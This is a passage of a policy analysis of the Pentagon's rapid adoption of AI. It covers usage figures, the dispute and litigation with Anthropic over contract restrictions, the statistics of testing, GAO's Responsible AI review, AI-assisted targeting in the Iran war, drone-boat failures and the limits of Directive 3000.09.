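Officials often cite the number of people using AI as evidence of success. In December 2025 the Department opened GenAI.mil, a website that offers its staff commercial AI models. Five months later it announced that 1.3 million people had used the site, according to DefenseScoop (2026). In June Michael said that monthly users had risen from 80,000 to 1.5 million in half a year, Military Times reports. By September Cameron Stanley, who runs the AI office, was citing up to 2 million users a week and calling the site "a huge win", according to MeriTalk.

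Adoption has plainly been fast, although these figures cover different periods and so don't form a trend. They measure reach, as Northrop Grumman's list of Global Hawk suppliers did. They count someone who asks a model to shorten an email the same as someone who uses it to plan an attack, and they don't measure whether the model's answers were right.

Under Hegseth's strategy, future funding should depend mainly on measures of use and "mission impact", which makes usage counts more important. Impact would be the better measure, but use is much easier to count. An office that wants to keep its AI budget therefore has a reason to get more people to use the tools, even for work the tools don't improve.

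### Companies, investors and hires

AI companies now spend heavily on politics, though much of the spending isn't about weapons. In their federal filings for 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on lobbying. The filings list the subjects a company lobbied on but not the amount it spent on each, so outsiders can't tell how much went to military contracts rather than to copyright or chip exports.

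The campaign money is larger. Leading the Future, a political fund that can raise unlimited sums, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its main backers were Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that also owns part of the autonomous-weapons maker Anduril. The fund mainly opposes strict AI regulation by the states. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour safeguards. Research on contributions gives little reason to think either sum buys votes directly, and neither was aimed at a particular weapon.

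Hiring has probably mattered more. Much of it has brought people from industry into the Department, whereas in the older cases generals retired into industry. Michael had been a senior executive at Uber, and Stanley came to the AI office from the private sector with a team that included others from industry. Michael Obadal left Anduril to become the Army's under-secretary in 2025. That June the Army also made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels, including Palantir's chief technology officer and OpenAI's head of product.

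The Department lacks people who understand AI, and industry is an obvious place to find them. None of these appointments shows that anyone favoured a former employer. But people from software firms are used to releasing a product early and fixing it later, and may see a year of testing as waste. That view would affect their decisions even if they had no financial interest in the result.

### The dispute with Anthropic

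Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, and in July 2025 it signed a $200 million contract with the Department. That September the Department asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

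According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth declared that using Claude in the Department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk". The Department's chief information officer then ordered Claude removed within 180 days and barred contractors from using it in their work for the Department.

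NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that Amodei objected to autonomous weapons partly on technical grounds, arguing that today's frontier models aren't reliable enough for them. He accepted that the military should make operational decisions, and said his two exceptions concerned broad areas of use.

The Cipher Brief reports that Michael gave senators the Department's reasons in May. He said Anthropic's terms prevented uses the Department wanted to develop, such as managing battles and directing interceptions. Anthropic had also asked whether the military had used its software inappropriately in the raid that captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro, and the question made Michael doubt that the company was a reliable partner. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had accepted the Department's terms.

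The Department's best argument is that a company can retrain a model after the military depends on it. A commander needs to know before an operation whether the software will refuse an order. But this argument is about who controls the model and doesn't address Amodei's claim about reliability. On this evidence, Hegseth overrode that claim when he set the contract terms. There is no public sign that he has yet put a frontier model in charge of a fully autonomous weapon, which would be the real test of Amodei's objection.

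Meanwhile, the military kept using Claude. War on the Rocks reports that Central Command used it through Palantir's Maven targeting software to help produce and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Senator Elissa Slotkin told Department officials in May that all the services were still using Anthropic's products. Hegseth's supporters could say this shows how dangerous it is to depend on one company, while his critics could say the Department evidently trusted the product in combat.

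Two courts have reached different results because Hegseth relied on two laws. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down his designation of Anthropic under one of them. That law covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and she found that openly enforcing a contract's limits was neither, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. She also found that the Department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

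On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the law turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson disagreed, writing that the law doesn't apply to "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

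Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority's reading could apply to every government contractor. On 20 November, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed similar rulings before. For now, the Department can keep excluding Claude.

The White House has not been consistent. The Cipher Brief cites news stories reporting that Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, personally overruled the designation for the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. The agency's revised contract reportedly omits the "any lawful use" wording and limits the use of Anthropic's tools on Americans' data. If the reports are right, one of Anthropic's two objections changed a decision, though not a decision made by Hegseth.

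Suppliers rarely object, but some have before. Bell Laboratories had doubts about Safeguard too, but stayed on as the prime contractor. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. By 1 May the Department had cleared eight other companies for its classified networks. A rival with similar doubts about its own model now has a strong reason not to write them into its contracts.

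### The case for speed

The Department's approval processes are too slow for this technology. Certifying that a system is secure enough for a government network can take twelve to eighteen months. If a company releases a new model every four months, an approved model will already be three or four versions out of date. Newer versions may make fewer mistakes, so the older one isn't necessarily safer. Accrediting a computing centre takes another six to eighteen months, and an engineer may wait most of a year for a security clearance. These figures come from a War on the Rocks article that criticises the strategy, so even some of the strategy's critics accept that approval is too slow.

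Advocates of faster military AI also cite recent wars. In Ukraine, drones fight other drones cheaply and in large numbers, and a Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that American forces need the same ability to protect themselves. The opening strikes of the war with Iran came at more than double the pace of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Michael says the Iran war also showed a need for uncrewed machines that can hunt for mines in the Strait of Hormuz.

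Some military tasks leave no time for human decisions. Michael hopes that Golden Dome's orbiting interceptors will hit a Chinese hypersonic missile in the first 90 seconds after launch. If the United States wants that defence, it will have to let software make many of the decisions.

Officials pressing for faster military AI most often cite China. Michael told senators that the United States leads in AI by six to twelve months, and that Chinese developers copy American models cheaply and remove their safeguards. Stanley told an audience in September that slowing down would be "unilateral disarmament".

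Software is also easier to correct than an aircraft. The Department can update a faulty model or stop using it without rebuilding anything, so buying early is less risky than it was with the F-35.

These arguments don't all support the same policy. Ukraine's experience is good evidence for buying drones and defences against them, but not for putting every new language model into use within 30 days. The number of targets in Iran shows how fast the staff worked, not how many targets were correct. And if the lead over China is six months or more, the Department has time for some tests that take longer than a month. Michael's estimate differs from the "bomber gap" of the 1950s because he says the United States is ahead, but officials could use almost any estimate to argue for speed, either to catch up or to keep a lead.

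### The objections

*Governance as a “Blocker”* (2026), a legal critique from George Washington University, argues that the strategy lets officials bargain away basic safeguards. A contract for "any lawful use" also shifts responsibility for managing risk from the supplier to the government. Hegseth told contracting officers to favour "objective" models but gave them no way to judge whether a model is objective. Meanwhile, experienced procurement staff are leaving through retirements, buyouts and layoffs.

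The last point matters most, because waiving a rule safely requires knowing why it exists, so a board with wide powers needs more expertise behind it. The critique predicts trouble but doesn't document a waiver that caused any.

War on the Rocks accepts speed as a goal but argues that the strategy will defeat it. Operators won't rely on a model in combat if nobody has tested how it fails, so skipping tests could slow adoption. The Department's 2 million weekly users suggest that distrust isn't stopping people from using AI for office work, but they may be more careful when lives depend on the answer.

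Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, objected to the pace before the strategy existed. The Department awarded contracts to four frontier AI companies in 2025, and she said proper testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than those contracts allowed. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, adds that the public and Congress often can't find out which systems the Department uses or whether they work. The suppliers' secrecy may keep even the Department from getting the data it needs to check the systems.

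Republicans have raised doubts too. Senator Joni Ernst, who chairs the subcommittee that heard Michael in May, said the Department was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions faster than Directive 3000.09 was designed to handle. Michael agreed that the directive "absolutely needs updating". He didn't say whether the new version would be stricter, only that it should account for the threat and change more often.

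Congress's defence policy act for 2026 contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*. Many speed up adoption, while others require the Department to develop standards. The House's bill for 2027 would create a programme to record and fix AI failures across the Department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

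### Which of the older methods carry over

| Older method | In military AI |
|---|---|
| Low first estimates | Changes: cheap introductory offers, and a continuing cost presented as a single payment |
| Rising cost of stopping | Weaker for any one model, because rivals sell substitutes |
| New purposes | Changes: the contract allows every lawful purpose from the start |
| Appeals to Congress over the Secretary | Reversed: the Secretary wants more, and Congress holds back |
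| Unfunded priorities lists | Apparently little used for 2027 |
| Local jobs | Weak for models, growing for drones |
| Lobbying and campaign money | Carries over, but much of it concerns regulation |
| Hiring | Changes: industry executives join the Department |
| Fielding before testing is finished | Carries over, at a faster pace |
| Weakening objectors | Carries over, and now affects a supplier |

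In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to federal agencies for $1 for a year. The price was low because private investors had already paid for the development, not because anyone concealed a higher estimate. But once staff have built their work around a tool, the government will find it hard to refuse the next price. Hegseth has told programme managers to require designs that let them swap one company's parts for another's, which is a sensible protection if the managers insist on it.

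The most important change may be that a general-purpose model has no single mission to test it against, whereas McNamara's staff could run calculations for each new B-70 mission. Under an "any lawful use" contract, a commander can move the model from summarising reports to ranking targets without a new purchase, so there may be no decision for an analyst to contest.

Local jobs haven't yet played much of a part in the push for faster military AI. A frontier model is developed in a few offices and data centres, without suppliers in 40 states. Autonomous weapons need factories, though, and Anduril is building one in Ohio that it expects to employ about 4,000 people. If Congress pays for hundreds of thousands of drones a year, their makers will have workers in many districts, and a future defense secretary may find drones as hard to cancel as Cheney found the V-22.

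Early fielding is the practice that applies most directly to military AI. Faults in the F-35 spread only as fast as Lockheed Martin could build aircraft, but a fault in a new AI model could reach most of the Department's users within a month of the model's release. The supplier might correct the fault just as quickly if someone noticed it.

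## What testing military AI receives before it is used

A supplier can't correct a fault in an AI model until somebody notices it. Faults in a missile are simple to notice in principle, because testers can fire one at a target, everyone can see whether it hits, and the missiles in the silos share its design. No single test like this exists for a frontier model, and the version in use next month may differ from the one testers tried.

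### Why a model is harder to assess than a missile

Testers can write questions like the ones officers will ask, but officers will soon ask questions the test did not cover. The answers can also be hard to mark. If a model summarises forty intelligence reports correctly but leaves out the one doubt that mattered, testers may disagree about whether it failed, and a count of successes means little until they agree.

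A supplier that retrains a model to make it better at one task can unintentionally make it worse at another. In a review of federal AI purchases, GAO also raised concerns that suppliers may train models on flawed data and that a model's performance may degrade over time. Performance can degrade even if nobody changes the model, for example when software trained to recognise last year's drones has to recognise this year's.

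Testers must also assess the people who use the model. Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, and users who have seen many good answers tend to stop checking. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 targets and 50 are wrong. Careful reviewers who catch 80 per cent of the mistakes let 10 through. If the supplier improves the model so that only 30 are wrong, but the reviewers become less careful and catch only 40 per cent of the mistakes, 18 get through, even though a test of the model alone would show an improvement.

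Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this kind of trust in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft with and without advice. People with no experience of AI were somewhat wary of it, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and those with more knowledge relied on it in a more balanced way. The participants were members of the public, so trained officers may behave differently. But if the pattern holds, giving a new tool to 2 million people at once will lead many of them to rely on it too much.

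### Parnas and the missile shield

People have argued for forty years about whether complex military software can be trusted before it is used in a war. In 1985 the office in charge of President Reagan's planned missile shield appointed the computer scientist David Parnas to a panel on the shield's computing. Parnas had advised the US Navy for years and didn't object to military work. He resigned from the panel within weeks and explained why in a set of short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985).

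Parnas started from the point that engineers can infer less from a few tests of software than from a few tests of most other things they build. If a bridge holds under ten tonnes and under twenty, it will hold under fifteen, so engineers can test a few loads and infer the rest. A program can work for inputs of ten and twenty and still fail for fifteen, because a faulty instruction may run only for that input. Large programs have too many possible states for anyone to test them all. Programmers come to trust such programs by putting them into use and correcting the faults that appear.

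This was impossible for the missile shield. Programmers would have to guess how Soviet warheads and decoys would behave. Nobody could stage a realistic attack by thousands of missiles, and a real one would be over too quickly for anyone to repair the software. Parnas claimed that nobody would ever have good grounds for believing that the shield would work, not that it was certain to fail.

The rest of the panel, known as the Eastport Study Group, replied that engineers could design the shield to suit the limits of software. If groups of satellites fought largely on their own, testers could examine one group at a time, and a fault in one needn't disable the others. Parnas answered that the groups would still have to exchange a lot of information to tell warheads from decoys. Groups that ran copies of the same program would also share its faults, so a single fault could disable several of them.

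Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories pointed to the telephone network as a vast computer system that worked reliably. Critics replied that telephone engineers learned from millions of real calls a day, that callers could redial after a wrong number, and that no enemy was trying to break the network. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment came closer to Parnas's view. In *SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software* (1988), it judged that the missile defense system had a significant chance of failing catastrophically the first time it fought a real war.

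Israel's Iron Dome has since shown that missile defence software can become trustworthy, but its engineers had the frequent real use that Parnas thought necessary. The system has fired at thousands of short-range rockets since 2011.

Parnas's argument applies more strongly to some military AI than to other kinds. Office tools get an enormous number of realistic trials every week, and a person can correct a bad memo. A model that helps run the first day of a war with a strong enemy will have had no such trials. Testers can now run millions of simulated cases cheaply, which Parnas's contemporaries couldn't, and this weakens his argument. But he was writing about programs that people had written line by line and could inspect, and his argument is stronger for neural networks because nobody can read them that way.

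### Ding on software and accidents

In *Machine Failing*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies what happened when armed forces put complex software into use. Most theories of military accidents concentrate on the unit operating the machine, but Ding looks at an earlier stage, when the service bought the software. Services usually wrote all the requirements at the start and received the product years later, so developers heard operators' complaints only after changing the design had become expensive.

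In July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly tracked the aircraft as climbing, but its displays did not show changes in altitude directly. The crew had to work them out, and some believed the aircraft was diving towards the ship. In 2003 Patriot batteries in Iraq and Kuwait mistook a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 for enemy missiles and killed three airmen. In 2017 sailors on the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* lost track of which touchscreen controlled the steering. The ship hit a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died.

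Ding contrasts these accidents with the 2021 airlift from Kabul, when Air Force developers who worked closely with planners kept correcting the planning software during the operation.

These cases are too few to show how often bad purchasing causes accidents, and poor training contributed to several of these accidents. Long records of testing also didn't prevent the Aegis and Patriot accidents. But Ding's explanation fits the cases well, and it partly supports Hegseth, who also wants developers to work directly with the troops who use their products. Frequent updates help if each one responds to something users reported, but not if users have nobody to report to or if the next version arrives before anyone has examined the last one.

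### A hundred trials a day

Suppose the Department uses one model for ten different tasks and wants 95 per cent confidence that it succeeds at least 99 per cent of the time at each. Testers would need to run 299 trials of each task without a failure, or 2,990 in all. If the model changes every 30 days and they repeat the tests for each new version, they would need about 100 successful trials a day.

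Even a model that exceeds the standard would often fail this test. If its true success rate were 99.5 per cent, which is half the failure rate the standard allows, it would pass all 299 trials for one task only about 22 per cent of the time. Testers could allow one failure per task, but they would then need 473 trials for each, or about 158 a day for all ten.

Automated testing makes some of this easy. If the task is to find tanks in photographs and people have already marked the tanks, a computer can run 2,990 trials in a morning. Written answers need more labour. If an expert takes 20 minutes to mark one, 100 answers take 33 hours, or a day's work for four or five people, which the Department can afford. But it can't automate a trial at sea or with a tired crew. If each trial of a drone boat takes two hours, 100 trials a day would keep 25 boats busy for eight hours a day.

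Testers also can't use automation to check whether the test cases resemble war. If every photograph shows a tank in a desert, 299 successes are little evidence that the model can recognize tanks in snow. A supplier may also train its next model on the test questions, deliberately or not, so the Department regularly needs new questions.

Testers can save work by reusing earlier results. If two versions of a model give the same answer to 90 per cent of the old cases, experts need to mark only the 10 per cent that changed. This works well for labels such as "tank" or "truck" but badly for written reports, which rarely match word for word. Comparing answers also can't reveal a mistake that both versions make.

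The Department already has a rule of this kind for weapons that shoot down drones. The services won't repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk", according to a Department statement reprinted in the St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. That is sensible for a gun or a radar jammer, but it would be harder to apply to a retrained model, because testers may have to repeat much of the review to find out whether retraining created a new risk.

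The simplest way to reduce testing is to update less often. If the Department adopted only every third version, the ten tasks would need about 33 trials a day. But skipping versions would conflict with Hegseth's 30-day rule for new models.

The Department is building more testing into its software work. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* describes an instruction, in force since September 2026, that connects operational evaluation to the automated systems that deliver software. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, the instruction treats code written by AI as unverified and requires a person to approve any AI-written change to a safety-critical function. These are good rules for AI that writes programs, but they don't establish how often a model that ranks targets gets the ranking wrong.

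### GAO's review of ten projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, is the best public evidence of what the Department checks. It covers Responsible AI, the Department's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. A 2021 memorandum set out six principles for this approach, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 efforts. Officials hoped that trust in AI would speed its adoption.

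GAO surveyed ten parts of the Department, including all the main services, and asked each about one project. AiF's *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники*, a Russian newspaper report on the review, describes several of these projects. The Army wants its next infantry fighting vehicle to have sensors that can spot enemy drones, the Navy is putting target recognition on uncrewed vessels, and the Marine Corps is testing AI agents to advise small units that have lost contact with their commanders.

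Six of the ten respondents said their offices had identified risks in using the system in operations, and four said they hadn't, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Any system that helps choose targets carries risks, so the six offices that had identified some were probably doing better than the other four. Seven respondents said someone would continuously monitor the system's output once it was in use, and three didn't know. Four said none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI principles, but nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to.

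Some of the projects were at an early stage, as GAO's Alissa Czyz explained in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. An official who doesn't know how an unfinished system will be monitored may not have reached that question yet.

Ten projects are too few to describe the Department, which reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026 and probably has more. GAO didn't choose the ten at random, and it warned against generalising from them. Even with a random sample, if three out of ten didn't know about monitoring, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent, or about 25 to 250 of the 378. The respondents were also describing their own work.

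The survey also can't show how Hegseth's AI strategy affected testing, because officials answered it between June and August 2025, months before he issued the strategy. The answers may show how uneven the safeguards already were.

GAO's findings about staff and plans cover the whole central programme, not just the sample. The Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest while their office was being reorganised. Military Times reports that 29 of the 64 planned efforts were incomplete in April. The working council that shares advice between the services didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four parts of the Department told GAO that the council could have helped with problems they ran into during that time.

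Some of the 64 efforts concern training and paperwork, so an unfinished plan doesn't prove that any system is unsafe. But the services sometimes lacked practical help. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an anonymous site's account of the review, reports that the Marine Corps said the Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified networks, and that the Air Force said suppliers' models lacked transparency about their data and methods. A tester who doesn't know what data a model was trained on will struggle to choose test cases that are new to it.

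Hegseth has also changed what "Responsible AI" means. GAO notes that under his strategy it means using models without suppliers' limits on lawful military uses. Since August 2025, the office in charge of Responsible AI has reported to Emil Michael, who also runs the board that removes barriers to AI. Michael may well want both speed and safety, but nobody in that office can now routinely take a disagreement with him to the Deputy Secretary.

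GAO recommended that the Department give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage. The Department agreed, but KJZZ reports that it had done neither by 22 October.

### Targeting in the war with Iran

During the 2026 war with Iran, Central Command used Claude through the Maven targeting software to help produce and rank about 1,000 targets in a day, the most consequential known use of a frontier model. Maven had already gone through years of trials. Soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps had used it repeatedly in exercises, and some of the results reached the press. Katrina Manson of Bloomberg reported in *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024) that the corps's soldiers identified a tank correctly about 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent.

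Those figures are too old to use for 2026, and they cover recognising objects in pictures, whereas Claude works mainly with text. The Department has published no comparable figures for the two systems together. The public doesn't know how many of the proposed targets were wrong, how many of those mistakes officers caught, or how long officers spent on each target. Dividing a day by 1,000 targets gives about a minute and a half each, but officers may have spent longer because many teams could have worked at once.

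Nobody has shown that AI caused a wrongful strike. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a strike during the war hit an elementary school beside an Iranian naval base in Minab, killing an estimated 120 children, and that the Pentagon opened an investigation. The public evidence doesn't establish whether AI helped choose that target. People made similar mistakes long before they had AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after analysts put the wrong building on the target list.

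The Department says that its AI doesn't choose or strike targets on its own and that a human is "always in the loop" for critical decisions. Dario Amodei's objection that frontier models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons doesn't apply to this kind of use, which his company allowed. The more relevant concern is whether the officers actually checked the AI's output. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that human control depends on understanding a system's limits through testing and training.

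In April the Joint Staff approved new targeting doctrine without announcing it. The doctrine describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it, and suggests that the speed of future wars may require complete autonomy. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't provide any, NDTV reports. The Joint Staff said the revision had taken several years, so the war probably didn't prompt it. In September, three Democratic senators wrote that the Pentagon might be pushing to adopt AI faster than it is putting controls in place.

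### Drone boats off California

The Navy's drone boats have failed more visibly. Reuters reported in August 2025 that during a test off California the month before, one boat stalled and another ran into it and over its deck. Some weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. He declined medical treatment. Reuters' sources blamed software faults and human error.

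That November, the *Wall Street Journal* reported a third incident, in which more than a dozen boats running Anduril's software stopped in the water during a Navy exercise. Sailors wrote afterwards that someone could die if the problems weren't corrected. Anduril replied that such tests are meant to find faults.

Anduril has a point, because these were trials, nobody died, and the boats weren't carrying weapons into battle. The failures also had at least one consequence. After the collisions, the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Department, suspended a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the firms supplying the boats' control software.

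The weakness was that production started before testing had finished. The boats were part of Replicator, which was supposed to field thousands of drones by August 2025, and a factory was already making dozens of boats a month when the tests went wrong. This is concurrency again, though milder than the F-35's, because new software can correct a boat's behaviour without changes to the hull. It isn't publicly known whether the corrected software later passed the trials that the first version failed.

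### The Army's command network

The Army official who objected was responsible for deciding whether software was secure enough to use. In July 2025 the Army gave Anduril and its partners, including Palantir, a contract worth about $100 million for a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control. This network would connect soldiers, sensors and commanders and let them use AI tools on the shared data.

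On 5 September Gabriele Chiulli, the Army's chief technology officer for this purpose, wrote in a memorandum that the prototype should count as "very high risk". Breaking Defense and Reuters reported that the Army couldn't control what each user saw, record what users did, or verify that the software was secure. Outside firms' applications were running on the network before anyone had assessed them. One had 25 serious weaknesses, and three others had more than 200 each awaiting review.

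Anduril said the memorandum described an early version and was out of date. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, presented it as part of the normal process of finding and fixing faults, and the Army said it had dealt with the main problems. If so, the Army answered the objection. An independent test would be better evidence than the Army's own statement, but no known attack has exploited the weaknesses.

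Chiulli's complaints matter for AI, although none concerned the quality of a model's advice. A model on a network that can't control access may show secret information to the wrong person, or give advice based on data that an enemy has altered. The case also shows that writing down a doubt can take little effort and be useful. Chiulli raised his less than two months after the contract, when the Army had a prototype in one division and could still change it easily.

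### Which checks bind

Whether a check protects anyone depends a good deal on who can set it aside.

| Check | Form | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| Operational testing before full production | Law | Congress; covers only major programmes |
| Department-wide framework for assessing AI models | Law, the 2026 defence act | Congress |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09 | Deputy Secretary, for urgent military need |
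| Retesting autonomous weapons after changes | Directive 3000.09 | The Department's leaders, who can also rewrite it |
| AI-written code counts as unverified | Department instruction | The Department's leaders |
| Responsible AI principles | Memorandum | No waiver needed |

The current version of Directive 3000.09 dates from January 2023. It defines autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. It requires designs that let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Deciding when and where to switch a weapon on can satisfy this requirement, so the directive does not require a human to approve each attack, as many people believe it does.

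Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive also requires realistic testing, and more testing whenever a weapon's software changes. The Department would therefore face something like the hundred trials a day if it put a frequently updated model into an autonomous weapon. The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review but not the separate legal review, though the Barrier Removal Board may be able to waive more. The armed forces must follow the law of war regardless of any waiver.

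Some uses don't need a waiver because the directive doesn't cover them. If a person chooses the target, the weapon is semi-autonomous and doesn't need the senior review. Software that only recommends targets isn't a weapon, so the directive didn't require that review for Claude and Maven in the war with Iran. Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The disagreement matters because a program manager who can describe a weapon as semi-autonomous has less to prove.

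A presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. That period ended in early September, and the Pentagon doesn't seem to have published a new version. The defence act for 2024 requires it to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. Later acts require reports on autonomous weapons it has approved and on any waivers. Congress will therefore find out if the Pentagon relaxes the directive, but would have to pass a law to stop the change.

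The defence act for 2026 goes further by ordering the Department to set up a team that will write common standards and test procedures for AI models by June 2027 and apply them to the major systems by January 2028. The board can't waive this requirement. But the act was signed in December 2025, so a model that changes monthly would go through about eighteen versions before the standards are due. The act also doesn't appear to forbid the use of a model that does badly, which is the same gap as in the law on operational testing.

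Congress was still working on the act for 2027 in the autumn of 2026. Besides the House's plan for recording AI failures, it was considering a Senate committee bill that would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority over operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The services already run their own tests, but this command would exist to promote autonomous weapons, and the office that is supposed to give a second opinion has lost much of its staff.

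Hegseth's own plan for such a command is Project Agincourt. The two officials who lead it wrote in an October letter that competitions, exercises and combat performance would decide which systems the Department buys in quantity, and that systems "will not be declared ready on paper", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. The letter gave no date for the start of operational testing. Meanwhile, the Army has orders to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and several other systems by fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027.
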